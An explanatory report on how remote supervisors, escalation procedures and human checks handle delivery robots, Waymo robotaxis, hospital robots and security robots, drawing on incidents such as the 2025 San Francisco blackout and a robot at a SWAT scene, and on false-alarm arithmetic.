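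Despite the headline, 99.2 percent is a share of distance, not of journeys. The robots cover more than 7,000 kilometres a month, so people are still involved in about 56 of those kilometres. A robot that needed a person for 20 metres of every 2.5-kilometre trip would score 99.2 percent, even though every trip involved human help. Ko's earlier report gave 99 percent as a share of deliveries, which is a much stronger claim. If the company was measuring distance then too, the estimate of one intervention in 42 hours of deliveries is far too optimistic.

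The share of distance travelled with human assistance also doesn't account for waiting time. A robot that waits at a kerb for five minutes for a supervisor's answer adds nothing to the human-assisted distance.

Baemin's fleet has little more than 20 robots, so nobody has tested the ratio on a larger one. Most of the robots are also probably parked at any given moment. Spread over 20 robots and 30 days, 7,000 kilometres is less than 12 kilometres per robot per day. At an average of 5 kilometres an hour, that is about 2.3 hours of driving in a 14-hour working day, or about three robots moving at a time. Baemin has made real progress, but supervising more than 20 robots is a lighter job for one operator than the ratio suggests.

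### Waymo's shared pool

In February 2026, Waymo had roughly 70 remote assistance agents for 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars. The fleet figure presumably includes cars that were charging or under repair, so there were fewer cars on the road per agent.

Waymo also reported more than 400,000 rides a week. If those rides were spread evenly, 70 agents working without a break could give each one at most about 1 minute 45 seconds. The true average must be lower, because some of the 70 belong to a team that handles crashes and works with emergency services.

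The agents answer requests from the whole fleet instead of having 43 cars each, which greatly reduces waiting. In the delivery example, a robot waits 30 seconds on average when two supervisors have 20 robots each. If the two share all 40 robots, the average wait drops to about 6 seconds, because a robot waits only when both are busy. A large pool of supervisors can therefore handle more robots per person than a supervisor working alone. The benefit disappears when every car needs help at once.

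### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of PG&E's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer.

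In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars began detecting dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above usual and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

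Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some accounts misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. After over 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, 62 by the company's count. Waymo notes that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. It also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

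*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports that when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., they found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. This was well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain every blockage.

At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent out an ambulance, but a disabled Waymo car blocked it. City staff called the company's hotline for emergency responders at 5:28 and 5:55 to ask when a recovery team would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32, firefighters set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. The city had twice messaged companies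 to avoid the area.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The city believes these figures are too low because its staff put their normal work before record-keeping. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency crews had to move cars themselves, while the city documented at least four.

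A similar failure had happened during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

### When requests arrive together

The blackout violated the assumption that requests are independent. Hundreds of cars needed help with the same problem at the same time, and a car that had been helped could reach another dark signal a few streets later. In a normal two hours, the 20 delivery robots make 20 requests, with a mean wait of 30 seconds. If the same 20 requests arrive in the same minute, the supervisor's average workload over the two hours is unchanged, but the mean wait rises to about 14 minutes and the last robot waits 28.

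One delay can also cause others. Soon after the blackout, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so one might have to move before the next could. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested that weak systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also said the cars might have lost contact with the agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, but Waymo itself blames the backlog.

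Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars ran into trouble. That would probably have helped, but suspension takes time to work because empty cars still have to get through dark junctions to park. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Missy Cummings, who had studied waiting times with simulated drones, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance.

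Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to its current scale. By the end of January 2026, it had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. At a city hearing in March, it also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most important problems first, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

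Marking the region is the most promising of these changes because it removes requests instead of answering them faster. It also means people check less often whether a car should cross a dark junction. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software can handle these junctions on its own, although an agent confirmed some of the crossings.

It is harder to judge whether Waymo now has enough staff for a surge. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a manager told the hearing that staffing for major incidents had improved but could not provide numbers. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reports that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026 and that the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty, but a ratio set for ordinary days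 does not show how many cars a blackout in one city could stop at once.

Companies with much smaller fleets face the same problem. A broken lift can stop every robot in a hospital, and a faulty map update can disrupt every delivery robot in a district. One answer often resolves all the requests that share a cause. If a supervisor can mark a bridge as closed once for all 20 robots, the work takes 90 seconds instead of half an hour. But a wrong answer would misdirect the whole fleet, so the supervisor should test each answer on one robot before sending it to the rest.

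## Escalation when a robot is stuck, damaged or in the way

Escalation means passing a problem to a person with more authority, skill or physical access than the remote supervisor. A remote supervisor can't lift a fallen robot back onto its wheels, for example, and often shouldn't decide whether a damaged robot is fit to drive. Companies usually escalate in steps, starting with the robot's own attempts to recover and ending with the emergency services.

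### The escalation ladder

The ladder below combines the procedures of several companies. The time limits are invented but plausible.

| Step | What triggers it | What information goes with it | Authority at this step | If that fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot itself | A blocked path, a lost position or a minor fault | None yet, but the robot records what it tries | To wait, retry or take another route | The robot calls the supervisor after 30 seconds |
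| Remote supervisor | The robot's request, a detected impact or a phone call from the street | Location, live picture, recent video, what the robot has tried | To guide or stop the robot | The call goes to the line manager after 1 minute |
| Line manager or incident team | A problem the supervisor can't solve, or possible injury or damage | All of that, plus the supervisor's notes | To order a retrieval or take the robot out of service | The call goes to the on-site contact after 2 minutes |
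| On-site contact or retrieval crew | Someone has to touch the robot | Exact place, the fault, how to move the robot safely | To move the robot or switch it off | A second crew gets the job after 5 minutes |
| Emergency services | Danger to people, a fire or a blocked emergency route | The hazard, the battery type, how to stop the robot, a direct number for the supervisor | To take charge of the scene | The caller keeps trying while staff keep people away |

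Escalation can start at any step. For example, if a robot's battery is smoking, the supervisor should call the fire brigade first and the line manager afterwards. Calling the police about a suspicious person needs stricter rules, which the next section covers.

### Serve's two routes

*Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026), written by Serve Robotics' head of safety, explains how the company handles trouble with its delivery robots. If a robot can't get past something, its software flags the problem and a remote supervisor guides it without involving anyone else. If the robot detects an impact, it immediately sends an alert with supporting data. A supervisor reviews the alert and, if necessary, passes it to an incident response team, which decides whether someone needs to collect the robot. Before the robot returns to work, the team looks for the root cause, makes any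 necessary changes and reconsiders how much risk to accept.

The automatic alert matters because a robot can often still drive after a collision. Without the alert, a robot that had knocked over a toddler might find a clear path and continue its delivery.

The robot's software makes the first judgement of severity. If the robot brushes against a blind person's cane without registering an impact, it sends no alert. A robot stuck on a railway line may also send the same message as one stuck behind a dustbin, that it can't go on. Streeter writes that the response depends on context as well as severity, which could cover the railway line, but he doesn't explain how context affects the response.

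Other delivery companies also keep people nearby for problems that nobody can solve remotely. According to DoorDash's *Meet Dot*, a local operations team handles these problems for the company's robot, Dot. Robomart's *Emergency Response Guide & Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) covers the RM5, a one-tonne delivery robot that drives on roads. Robomart always assigns a crew to an RM5 that has crashed or can't drive.

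Some of this work is hard for outsiders to see. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports fieldwork that found operators hiding in nearby buildings and coming out only when customers had trouble collecting their orders. Restaurant and shop staff also did troubleshooting, and called for extra robots through an "SOS" feature in an app. City officials who watch such a trial may conclude that the robots need no one on site, and be surprised when the company expands without the hidden staff.

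### Cognicept's line managers and hotel desks

*Human in the loop key to unstructured operations, says Cognicept* (Demaitre, 2019) describes an earlier escalation process at Cognicept Systems, a Singapore company that supervised robots for other firms. Junior operators handled most calls and passed technical problems to a line manager, who had a more technical background and oversaw five operators. If nobody could solve the problem remotely, Cognicept messaged a local contact, such as a hotel's front desk or a warehouse foreman. The contact depended on the shift and location.

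Cognicept's operators could unlock a robot that had shut down after hitting something small, such as a shoe. If the robot had tipped over, they kept it locked until they had checked all its sensor data and alerted someone.

Communications of the ACM's *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop* reports that the company had 14 operators, whose work included supervising 60 hotel delivery robots made by Savioke. A drunk wedding guest once took one of the robots up to his room. The operators noticed strange error codes, checked the video and saw him showing the robot to his friends. The operators knew where it was, but hotel staff had to go and get it.

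### Hospital staff as helpers

Staff at one desk are usually the local contact for a hotel robot, but a hospital robot often depends on whichever nurse or porter is nearby, and that person has other work to do.

Most of the help that robots need from staff is routine. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulates two delivery robots using 33,079 real transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. Staff have to load the robot, receive the delivery and, after some trips, clean the robot. The simulation also gives each trip a 2 percent chance of a fault that takes a worker 12 minutes on average to fix. Averaged over all trips, faults take up only about 14 seconds of staff time per trip, but the full 12 minutes fall on the worker who handles the fault.

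The calls came at worse times than they would have by chance. When the dispatch software chose robot trips to reduce late deliveries, 46 percent of them began when every porter was busy, compared with 18 percent when it chose about the same number of trips at random. A likely reason is that a robot looks most useful when deliveries are about to run late, which is also when porters have the least time to help it.

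Siwek and Świetlicka then allowed a robot to set off only if workers were free to load it and to receive the delivery. This halved the calls to staff and reduced average lateness by about 8 percent, mostly because the robots made fewer trips. Using porters alone still gave the lowest average lateness. The handling times and fault rate are assumptions, and the simulated porters had plenty of spare time, so a hospital with too few porters might get different results. A hospital could easily try the rule for a week.

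Studies of real hospitals also find that robots can burden staff, though not everywhere. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies of hospital robots. Five linked robots to more work and more errors, while seven found that staff valued them for reducing their workload. In three studies, staff took on new roles and tasks against their will. One nurse was taking a patient from recovery when a robot's call overrode the lift controls. The nurse and patient ended up in the basement and had to wait until the robot finished.

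Staff on busy wards seem to have the least patience for robots that get in the way. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review, describes a study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which staff on an acute medical ward hardly tolerated a delivery robot because it interrupted their work. MultiCare, a health system in Washington State, introduced 14 Moxi delivery robots in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Nurses complained that the robots got in the way, but managers also said the robots made no financial sense, so the burden on staff was probably only part of the reason.

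A hospital can reduce the burden by naming one helper per shift and giving that person time for the job. The robot should call the helper first, then a deputy if the helper doesn't answer. It should call the nearest nurse only if it is blocking something urgent.

### When the public has to reach the supervisor

Sometimes a passer-by notices the problem first. On 15 January 2026, a Coco Robotics delivery robot stopped on a railway line in Miami and was hit by a passenger train. A witness quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) said that the robot had been there for about 15 minutes and that a delivery courier had called the company before the collision. Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure", according to Futurism's *On the Rails*. Nobody was reported hurt, but US congressman Patronis (2026) wrote to the National Transportation Safety Board that he could imagine a far more severe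 collision.

The courier called the company, as a company would want a passer-by to do, but that wasn't enough. A company that receives such a call has to contact the railway immediately, because its own crew may arrive too late and can't stop a train. Its supervisors therefore need the railway's emergency number before the robots start work near the line.

A phone number on the robot is the simplest way for the public to report trouble. Serve Robotics prints one in raised lettering and braille, but staff answer it only during operating hours, according to the company's *Our commitments to accessibility*. A call about a robot stranded after closing time could therefore go unanswered. Diaz's *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)* explains that emergency services have round-the-clock access to operations centres that can pause, reroute or disable a robot. A separate line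 for emergency services helps only if staff answer it, and dispatchers who called Waymo's during the San Francisco blackout mostly waited on hold.

A stop button lets people nearby halt a robot without phoning support. The RM5 has a red one near its front right corner, next to a code that a police officer can scan to reach support and see the robot's details. Robomart reserves the button for emergency workers. That seems too strict for a one-tonne machine with a top speed of 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), since a pedestrian may be the only person close enough to prevent an injury. Pranksters would press it too, and could strand the robot in the middle of a road, but a supervisor alerted to each press could deal with most of those cases.

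A stopped robot can still block the way. To push an RM5 aside, someone first has to secure its wheels, or it may roll away. They then have to open a panel behind the left rear wheel and hold a switch for 20 seconds to release the brakes. A firefighter could learn this in a few minutes, but is unlikely to work it out during a fire.

Barriers can also fail to stop a robot. In *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity* (1st Responder News), Richard Gorman, a fire chief in Jersey City, describes how an Avride delivery robot drove into a fire scene marked off with chest-high tape. Firefighters lowering a 35-foot (11-metre) ladder near power lines stopped to watch the robot, then moved the ladder and a hose so that it could leave. Avride's local manager said that the robot would have recognised a traffic cone, which is closer to the height of its sensors. Fire crews can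 set out cones, but requiring robots to recognise the tape that crews already use would be more sensible.

### The SWAT operation in Arizona

On 15 June 2026, DoorDash's robot Dot drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, where a SWAT team was responding to a possible weapons incident. Prada (2026) reports in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* that officers repeatedly ordered the robot to turn round. It stayed even when they set off a flashbang, a grenade that stuns people with light and noise. The police eventually contacted DoorDash, and a technician took the robot away in a truck.

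According to Moritz, a legal writer, DoorDash said that Dot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting. If that is true of what the robot did once it was inside the cordon, the design is at fault, because a stationary robot still obstructed an area the police needed to keep clear.

Most steps of the escalation ladder helped little in this incident. The robot responded by stopping. DoorDash's remote operators can step in when Dot has a problem, but it is unclear whether one was watching or tried to back the robot out. If Dot's software treated the officers as ordinary obstacles, nothing would have triggered a request for help. The retrieval crew solved the problem, but a technician had to go to a scene where the police suspected there were weapons. A stop button would not have helped, because the robot had already stopped and an officer would have had to walk up to it to press the button.

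The police needed a phone number that reached a supervisor within seconds, and the supervisor needed to be able to drive or direct the robot out the way it had come. A robot could also call its supervisor when an officer gives it a hand signal. It shouldn't simply obey the signal, since anyone could give one.

Gadget Review's *DoorDash's Delivery Robot Crashed an Active SWAT Scene* mentions another proposal: linking robots' maps to emergency dispatch systems so that the robots automatically avoid incidents. Such closed zones would probably keep many robots away, but setting them up takes time. If a dispatcher needs five minutes to mark the zone, a robot at walking pace can travel 450 metres before it is closed. Robots already inside need a rule for getting out, and police may not want to tell a delivery company where they are about to raid a house. Closed zones can therefore reduce calls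 to supervisors, but someone must still be available to answer the rest.

### Design faults to look for

An escalation ladder without deadlines can leave a robot waiting at any step. If everyone in the table above uses their full time, 8.5 minutes pass before the second crew gets the job. With a 20-minute drive, the robot waits 28.5 minutes, nearly twice as long as the Miami robot reportedly stood on the tracks. That wait is acceptable for a robot stuck in a flower bed, but for railways, fire exits and ambulance entrances, the company needs a shorter escalation process that the robot's location triggers automatically. Streeter's account of Serve's procedure gives no time limit for any step.

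Escalation can also fail when a problem is sent to a team and no one person is responsible for it, because everyone can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The person who escalates a problem should remain its owner until a named colleague accepts it, since a message may go unread.

Information can also get lost when one person or company hands a problem to another. Gorman complains that remote operators are slow to take over because they first try to find out how and why the robot got into trouble. The records listed in the table would save them some of that time. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, told Communications of the ACM that a company that hires outside supervisors loses direct knowledge of when its robots need help. Its engineers may then never fix the cause of the problems.

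Finally, a company needs a rule for returning a robot to service. If a passer-by sets a fallen robot back on its wheels, it may drive off with a bent sensor. Cognicept's lock and Serve's search for the root cause both prevent this, but fully investigating every harmless fall would keep too many robots off the street. A reasonable compromise is to let a supervisor release a robot after a remote check if it only tipped over, and to require the incident team's approval if it may have hit a person.

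## Security robots and escalation to guards and police

A security robot alerts a person because someone nearby may be in danger or breaking a rule, whereas a delivery robot usually does so because it is stuck. A mistaken alert from a security robot can send a guard or police officer after an innocent person. To reduce that risk, security companies have a remote analyst check alarms and follow the site's written instructions for each kind of event, called post orders.

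### From alarm to response

Suppose someone forces a side door of an office building at 2 a.m. Steps 1 to 3 follow Cobalt's account of how its patrol robots and remote staff handle such events, and steps 4 to 6 follow Knightscope's. Both are American companies describing their own systems, so their accounts show the intended process and not how reliably it works.

1. The door's sensor raises an alarm. According to Cobalt Robotics' *How to use Cobalt Access Control Monitoring with OnGuard*, the robot sets off at once if the customer has chosen a robot response for that door and that type of alarm.
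2. A remote analyst works out what is happening, and can drive the robot if necessary, as Cobalt Robotics' *Robot Specialists* (2018) explains.
3. The analyst applies the post orders. If they require nothing more, the analyst closes the alarm. Otherwise, the customer's security desk receives a second alarm with a link to the details.
4. The analyst speaks to the intruder through the robot, which Knightscope calls a "talk down", or plays a recorded message.
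5. If the post orders require it, the analyst sends a guard.
6. If a crime is under way, the analyst can call the police.

Knightscope writes post orders for each robot at each site, with contacts and escalation steps for every type of incident. A hypothetical entry for a side door might read: "If the night cleaner is there, close the alarm. If the door is open and nobody is visible, send the guard. If a stranger is inside, speak to them and send the guard. If anyone is hurt or threatened, call 911 first." If the cleaning company sent someone new, following this entry would mean treating the new cleaner as a stranger and sending the guard. Cobalt's analysts can change post orders as well as follow them, so they can correct such mistakes.

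Both companies have changed since they published these accounts. Cobalt Robotics, now called Cobalt AI, announced its sale to the businessman Dean Drako in June 2024. According to Cobalt AI's *Cobalt® Security Robot*, the company still offered robots with human verification in April 2026. However, most of its 2026 announcements on *News & Updates* are about software that filters alarms from robots and other sources.

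Knightscope has changed the order of the escalation steps. As of November 2026, its *The Autonomous Security Force* describes seven levels, the first three of which are automatic. Sensors detect an event, software closes routine alarms, and the machines investigate together and may play a voice warning. An analyst then checks whatever remains, a supervisor decides whether to escalate it, a guard responds on site, and the police come last. The guards may now be Knightscope's own, since the company bought a guard firm in 2026, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. In November, Knightscope executives explained to analysts how they would combine robots with traditional guarding, according to Bosch's *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* (2026).

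Under human-on-the-loop supervision, a security robot can warn someone before any human has looked at the alarm. Knightscope's *How To Train Your Security Robot* (2020) gives "the authorities have been notified of your presence" as an example of an automatic message. If the robot plays it as soon as it detects a person, the message may be false, and the listener may be an employee walking to her car. A safer message would be "This area is closed. Press the button if you need help," provided that somebody responds when the button is pressed.

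### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real intrusions are rare. Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is a real intrusion, and the detector catches 95 percent of intrusions and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. Out of 100,000 events, it catches 95 of the 100 intrusions and flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless events. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22.

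In general, if *p* is the share of events that are intrusions, *s* the share of intrusions that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table shows how the result changes with each number and how an analyst affects it. The analyst is assumed to confirm 95 percent of real alarms and 5 percent of false ones.

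| Case, per 100,000 events | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 95 | 1,998 | 1 in 22 |
| The detector catches every intrusion | 100 | 1,998 | 1 in 21 |
| The detector flags 0.2% of harmless events | 95 | 200 | 1 in 3 |
| Intrusions are ten times rarer | 9.5 | 2,000 | 1 in 210 |
| An analyst checks each alarm in the starting case | 90 | 100 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

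Alarms become much more reliable when the detector flags fewer harmless events, but making it more sensitive barely helps. The same robot will also seem much worse at a quiet site than at a busy one, because nearly all its alarms at the quiet site are false.

Alarms about a person's behaviour are probably harder to get right than alarms about their presence. Kyoto University's *CREST project* studied how robots might encourage good conduct in public places. Its researchers tested software on recorded actions, many of them misbehaviour that a robot guard might have to recognise, and the software's top prediction was correct about 55 percent of the time.

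### What a human check gains and costs

If a guard needs 10 minutes to investigate each alarm, the 2,093 alarms take about 350 hours. If the analyst in the table first spends one minute on each, the checks take 35 hours and the guard's visits another 32, for a total of 67 hours. However, the analyst wrongly dismisses about 5 of the 95 intrusions that the detector caught, so the site misses about 10 in 100 intrusions instead of 5.

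The analyst spends about 33 of the 35 hours on false alarms. An analyst who closed every alarm without looking would be right 95 percent of the time, which makes it tempting to stop looking carefully. A company can test whether its analysts are still paying attention by staging a few unannounced intrusions. The next section covers automation bias, the related tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

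Cobalt and Knightscope both promise to remove 90 percent of the noise before it reaches analysts. Alarm overload is probably a real problem. Cobalt AI reports that 71 percent of the 21 security leaders it interviewed described it, although the company sells the remedy. But a 90 percent reduction is weak evidence of safety. If software closed nine in ten of the 2,093 alarms and every alarm it closed was false, nearly half of the remaining 209 would be real. Closing nine in ten at random would reduce the workload just as much but dismiss about 85 of the 95 detected intrusions. A buyer needs to know what share of real intrusions the software dismisses, which staged intrusions could also measure.

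### Acts reserved for people

Security companies normally have people, rather than robots, identify a suspect, detain someone, use force or call the police. Each of these acts can seriously harm an innocent person and depends on facts that a camera may not capture.

Software can suggest who someone is, but a person should decide whether the match is right and whether it matters. Knightscope's robots compare faces, licence plates and phone signals with a list that the customer keeps. A plate identifies a car, but someone other than the owner may be driving. The list itself can be unfair, because customers may add anyone they consider, in Knightscope's words, "a problematic individual or a suspicious person". In *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity, They’re a Privacy Disaster*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2021) objects to robots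 programmed to judge people in this way. A human check only partly answers this objection, because the software has already singled somebody out by the time the analyst looks.

Even human guards usually avoid detaining people. *Force Multiplier*, a 2018 article in ASIS International's magazine for the security profession, quotes Steve Reinharz, the founder of a security robot company, who thinks guards should move people with bad intentions away from a site rather than hold them. A 400-pound (180-kilogram) robot could trap someone just by parking in a doorway, so it should be programmed to always leave a way out. A guard who stops someone can hear an explanation, notice that the person is ill and let them go.

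Using force requires judging how immediate a threat is and how little force would end it, and an injury cannot be undone. Cobalt and Knightscope mention cameras, loudspeakers, lights and sirens in describing their patrol robots, but no weapons.

As an earlier section argued, a person should also decide whether to report someone to the police. Alarms about hazards can be automatic. For example, Cobalt's customers can have a carbon monoxide alarm set off a siren without waiting for an analyst.

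### The analyst and the guard at the door

Many guards would object that a remote analyst knows less than they do. A guard at the door recognises the tenant who always forgets his keys, can smell alcohol or smoke, and hears the argument round the corner. An analyst covering several buildings sees only a stranger pulling at a handle. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company in Ohio, told 404 Media's partner Proof News that calming a tense situation takes a human touch. Sparks has a business interest in saying so, but her point is hard to dispute.

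The analyst's background also matters. In 2018, Cobalt's analysts came from hospitality, food service and other fields, and none had worked with robots before. Knightscope says its analysts are former soldiers, police officers or security staff. Analysts from either company may be good at the job, but they don't know the tenant.

The analyst does have some advantages. They may be able to check badge records and several cameras at once, and the intruder can't hurt them. Hodgens, who works for the security robot company Asylon, recommends sending a robot to a potentially dangerous alarm first to keep guards safe. That is a good argument at night, when a guard may be working alone.

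The analyst should probably phone the guard or another local contact before calling the police, unless someone is in immediate danger. The guard may know at once who the stranger is. If the site has no guard, the post orders should name a staff member who will answer the phone at night.

Whether the robot or the guard should go first also depends on which is closer. ASIS International's *How to Prepare to Implement a Technically Driven Security Model* advises companies to collect data on how long each takes to reach an alarm before deciding which to send. At walking pace, a robot 300 metres away needs more than three minutes, while a guard 50 metres away needs about half a minute. A fixed camera covering the door gives the analyst a view immediately, so a robot is most useful where there is no camera and no guard nearby.

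### Whether people obey a robot guard

A spoken warning works only if people take the robot seriously, and often they don't. For the Kyoto project, Kazuki Mizumaru and colleagues studied how a human guard walks up to people. Before a reprimand, the guard walked slightly faster than in a friendly approach (1.3 metres per second instead of 1.1) and took a short cut at the end. The researchers then had a robot approach pedestrians who were using their phones while walking. Significantly more of them complied when the robot copied the reprimanding approach than when it copied the friendly one.

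Schneider, Kanda and colleagues had a robot give the same reprimand in a shopping centre and studied why people ignored it. According to a summary in *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024), people ignored the robot because they thought its technology was immature. Significantly fewer people ignored it when it used a strategy designed to counter this attitude, though a noticeable share still did.

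Edirisinghe and colleagues tried to give a robot the authority of a human guard. They interviewed three professionals, dressed the robot in a guard's uniform and had it manage a queue at a children's event for 10 days. It showed people to the end of the line, made announcements and reprimanded those who misbehaved. Visitors generally complied, and both they and the staff liked the robot. But a person stealing a bicycle has much more reason to defy a robot than a parent waiting for an amusement does.

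In older work that Edirisinghe and colleagues also cite, Jodi Forlizzi and colleagues found that people who believed a robot was monitoring them tended to judge it slow and unintelligent, and felt they could escape any consequences. This suggests that a thief might think the same. If so, the effect of a robot's warning depends largely on the guard who may follow it, and regular trespassers will soon learn whether one ever comes. In Tempe, Arizona, a patrol robot told an onlooker to "leave the premises", and a video of him outwitting it went viral.

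Evidence on how much a guard improves compliance after a robot's warning is hard to find. Mizumaru's experiment compared two ways of approaching people, so it doesn't show whether calling a guard would have persuaded those who refused. A site could test this cheaply by randomly assigning each harmless refusal to either a second spoken warning or a visit from a guard.

Following a security robot's post orders doesn't always lead to a good result. In 2017, an animal charity in San Francisco used a Knightscope robot that was driving homeless people off the pavement, according to reporting cited by ASIS International. The city ordered the charity to keep its robots off the pavement or pay $1,000 a day. An analyst who followed the post orders perfectly would not have prevented the problem, because the fault lay in what the charity wanted the robot to do.

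### People who attack robots

Some people go beyond ignoring a robot and hit it. Sachie Yamada and colleagues, also in the Kyoto University project, studied nine children who had seriously abused a robot and found that the abuse typically developed in four stages: the children approached the robot, abused it mildly, attacked it physically and then escalated the attack.

The researchers then analysed 12 hours of recordings of 522 children near a robot. Children were more likely to approach when others were already there. They were more likely to abuse the robot, mildly or physically, when another child did the same, and more likely to escalate when others encouraged them. These are correlations, and the children may have had other reasons to behave alike. Still, the pattern is a good reason for a robot to alert its supervisor at the first mild abuse in a group. A few words from staff may be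 enough at that point, but if the alert comes only after a child kicks the robot, others may be about to join in.

It is less clear what the robot should do in the meantime. In a laboratory study by Jorge Gallego Pérez and colleagues, a robot used a version of a disciplinary technique in which parents withdraw affection. It worked significantly better on children aged eight or nine than on seven-year-olds, and the researchers concluded that robots should adapt to the individual child.

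Adults attack security robots too. In Huntington Park, California, people knocked over a Knightscope robot soon after the police introduced it in 2019, and a cyclist later rode into it on purpose. Officers used the robot's recordings to find the people who had knocked it over, and the police chief told NBC News that they had treated the attack like a significant crime. The robot costs up to $70,000 a year to lease, so damaging it causes a real loss, but only of property. Post orders should reserve urgent police calls for cases where a person is at risk.

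### An emergency button that didn't reach the police

The robot in Huntington Park also shows how escalation can fail when a member of the public starts it. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) describes a fight near the robot, which had "POLICE" written on its body. Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button repeatedly. It told her to step out of the way, then continued along its route, stopping now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean. Guebara's friend called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head.

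The robot's button called Knightscope, not the police department, and NBC News does not explain why nobody at Knightscope answered. Only Knightscope could watch the robot's live video. The police chief said the department had not advertised the button or put up signs about the robot because it was still working out its procedures. But the word "POLICE" on the robot was enough to suggest that the button would call the police. Until the police had tested the button, they could have covered it with a label saying "Not working. Call 911."

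A Knightscope executive confirmed to NBC News that the robot deters crime partly because people don't know what it can do. That uncertainty can also mislead someone who needs an ambulance, and one visitor to the park asked whether she should still call 911.

Robots have also had trouble with routine jobs such as responding to alarms. San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024. A spokesperson told Proof News that it didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded, and that it struggled to scan badges and find its way. The airport turned down a one-year lease at $21,000. Patrolling can also be dangerous. In 2016, a Knightscope robot ran over a 16-month-old boy's foot in a shopping centre. The company said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he ran backwards into it.

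### Evidence on crime, response times and false alarms

The most detailed crime figures come from the Huntington Park police, who compared the robot's patrol area in June to December 2019 with the same months of 2018. Government Fleet reports that crime reports fell from 48 to 26, citations fell from 120 to 38, and calls for service fell by 10 percent. Arrests rose from 11 to 14, although the published table lists this as a reduction.

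If crime reports arrived independently and at the same underlying rate in both years, a change from 48 to 26 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The drop therefore probably had a cause, but it may not have been the robot. The police published no figures for a similar area without a robot. Construction of an aquatics centre blocked part of the park's path in 2019 and may have kept visitors away. Officers also wrote far fewer citations, so they may have spent less time there and recorded fewer crimes as a result. By the time of the NBC News report, police had asked for the robot's footage only when somebody had damaged the robot. Any early effect on crime therefore came from the robot's presence rather than from evidence it collected.

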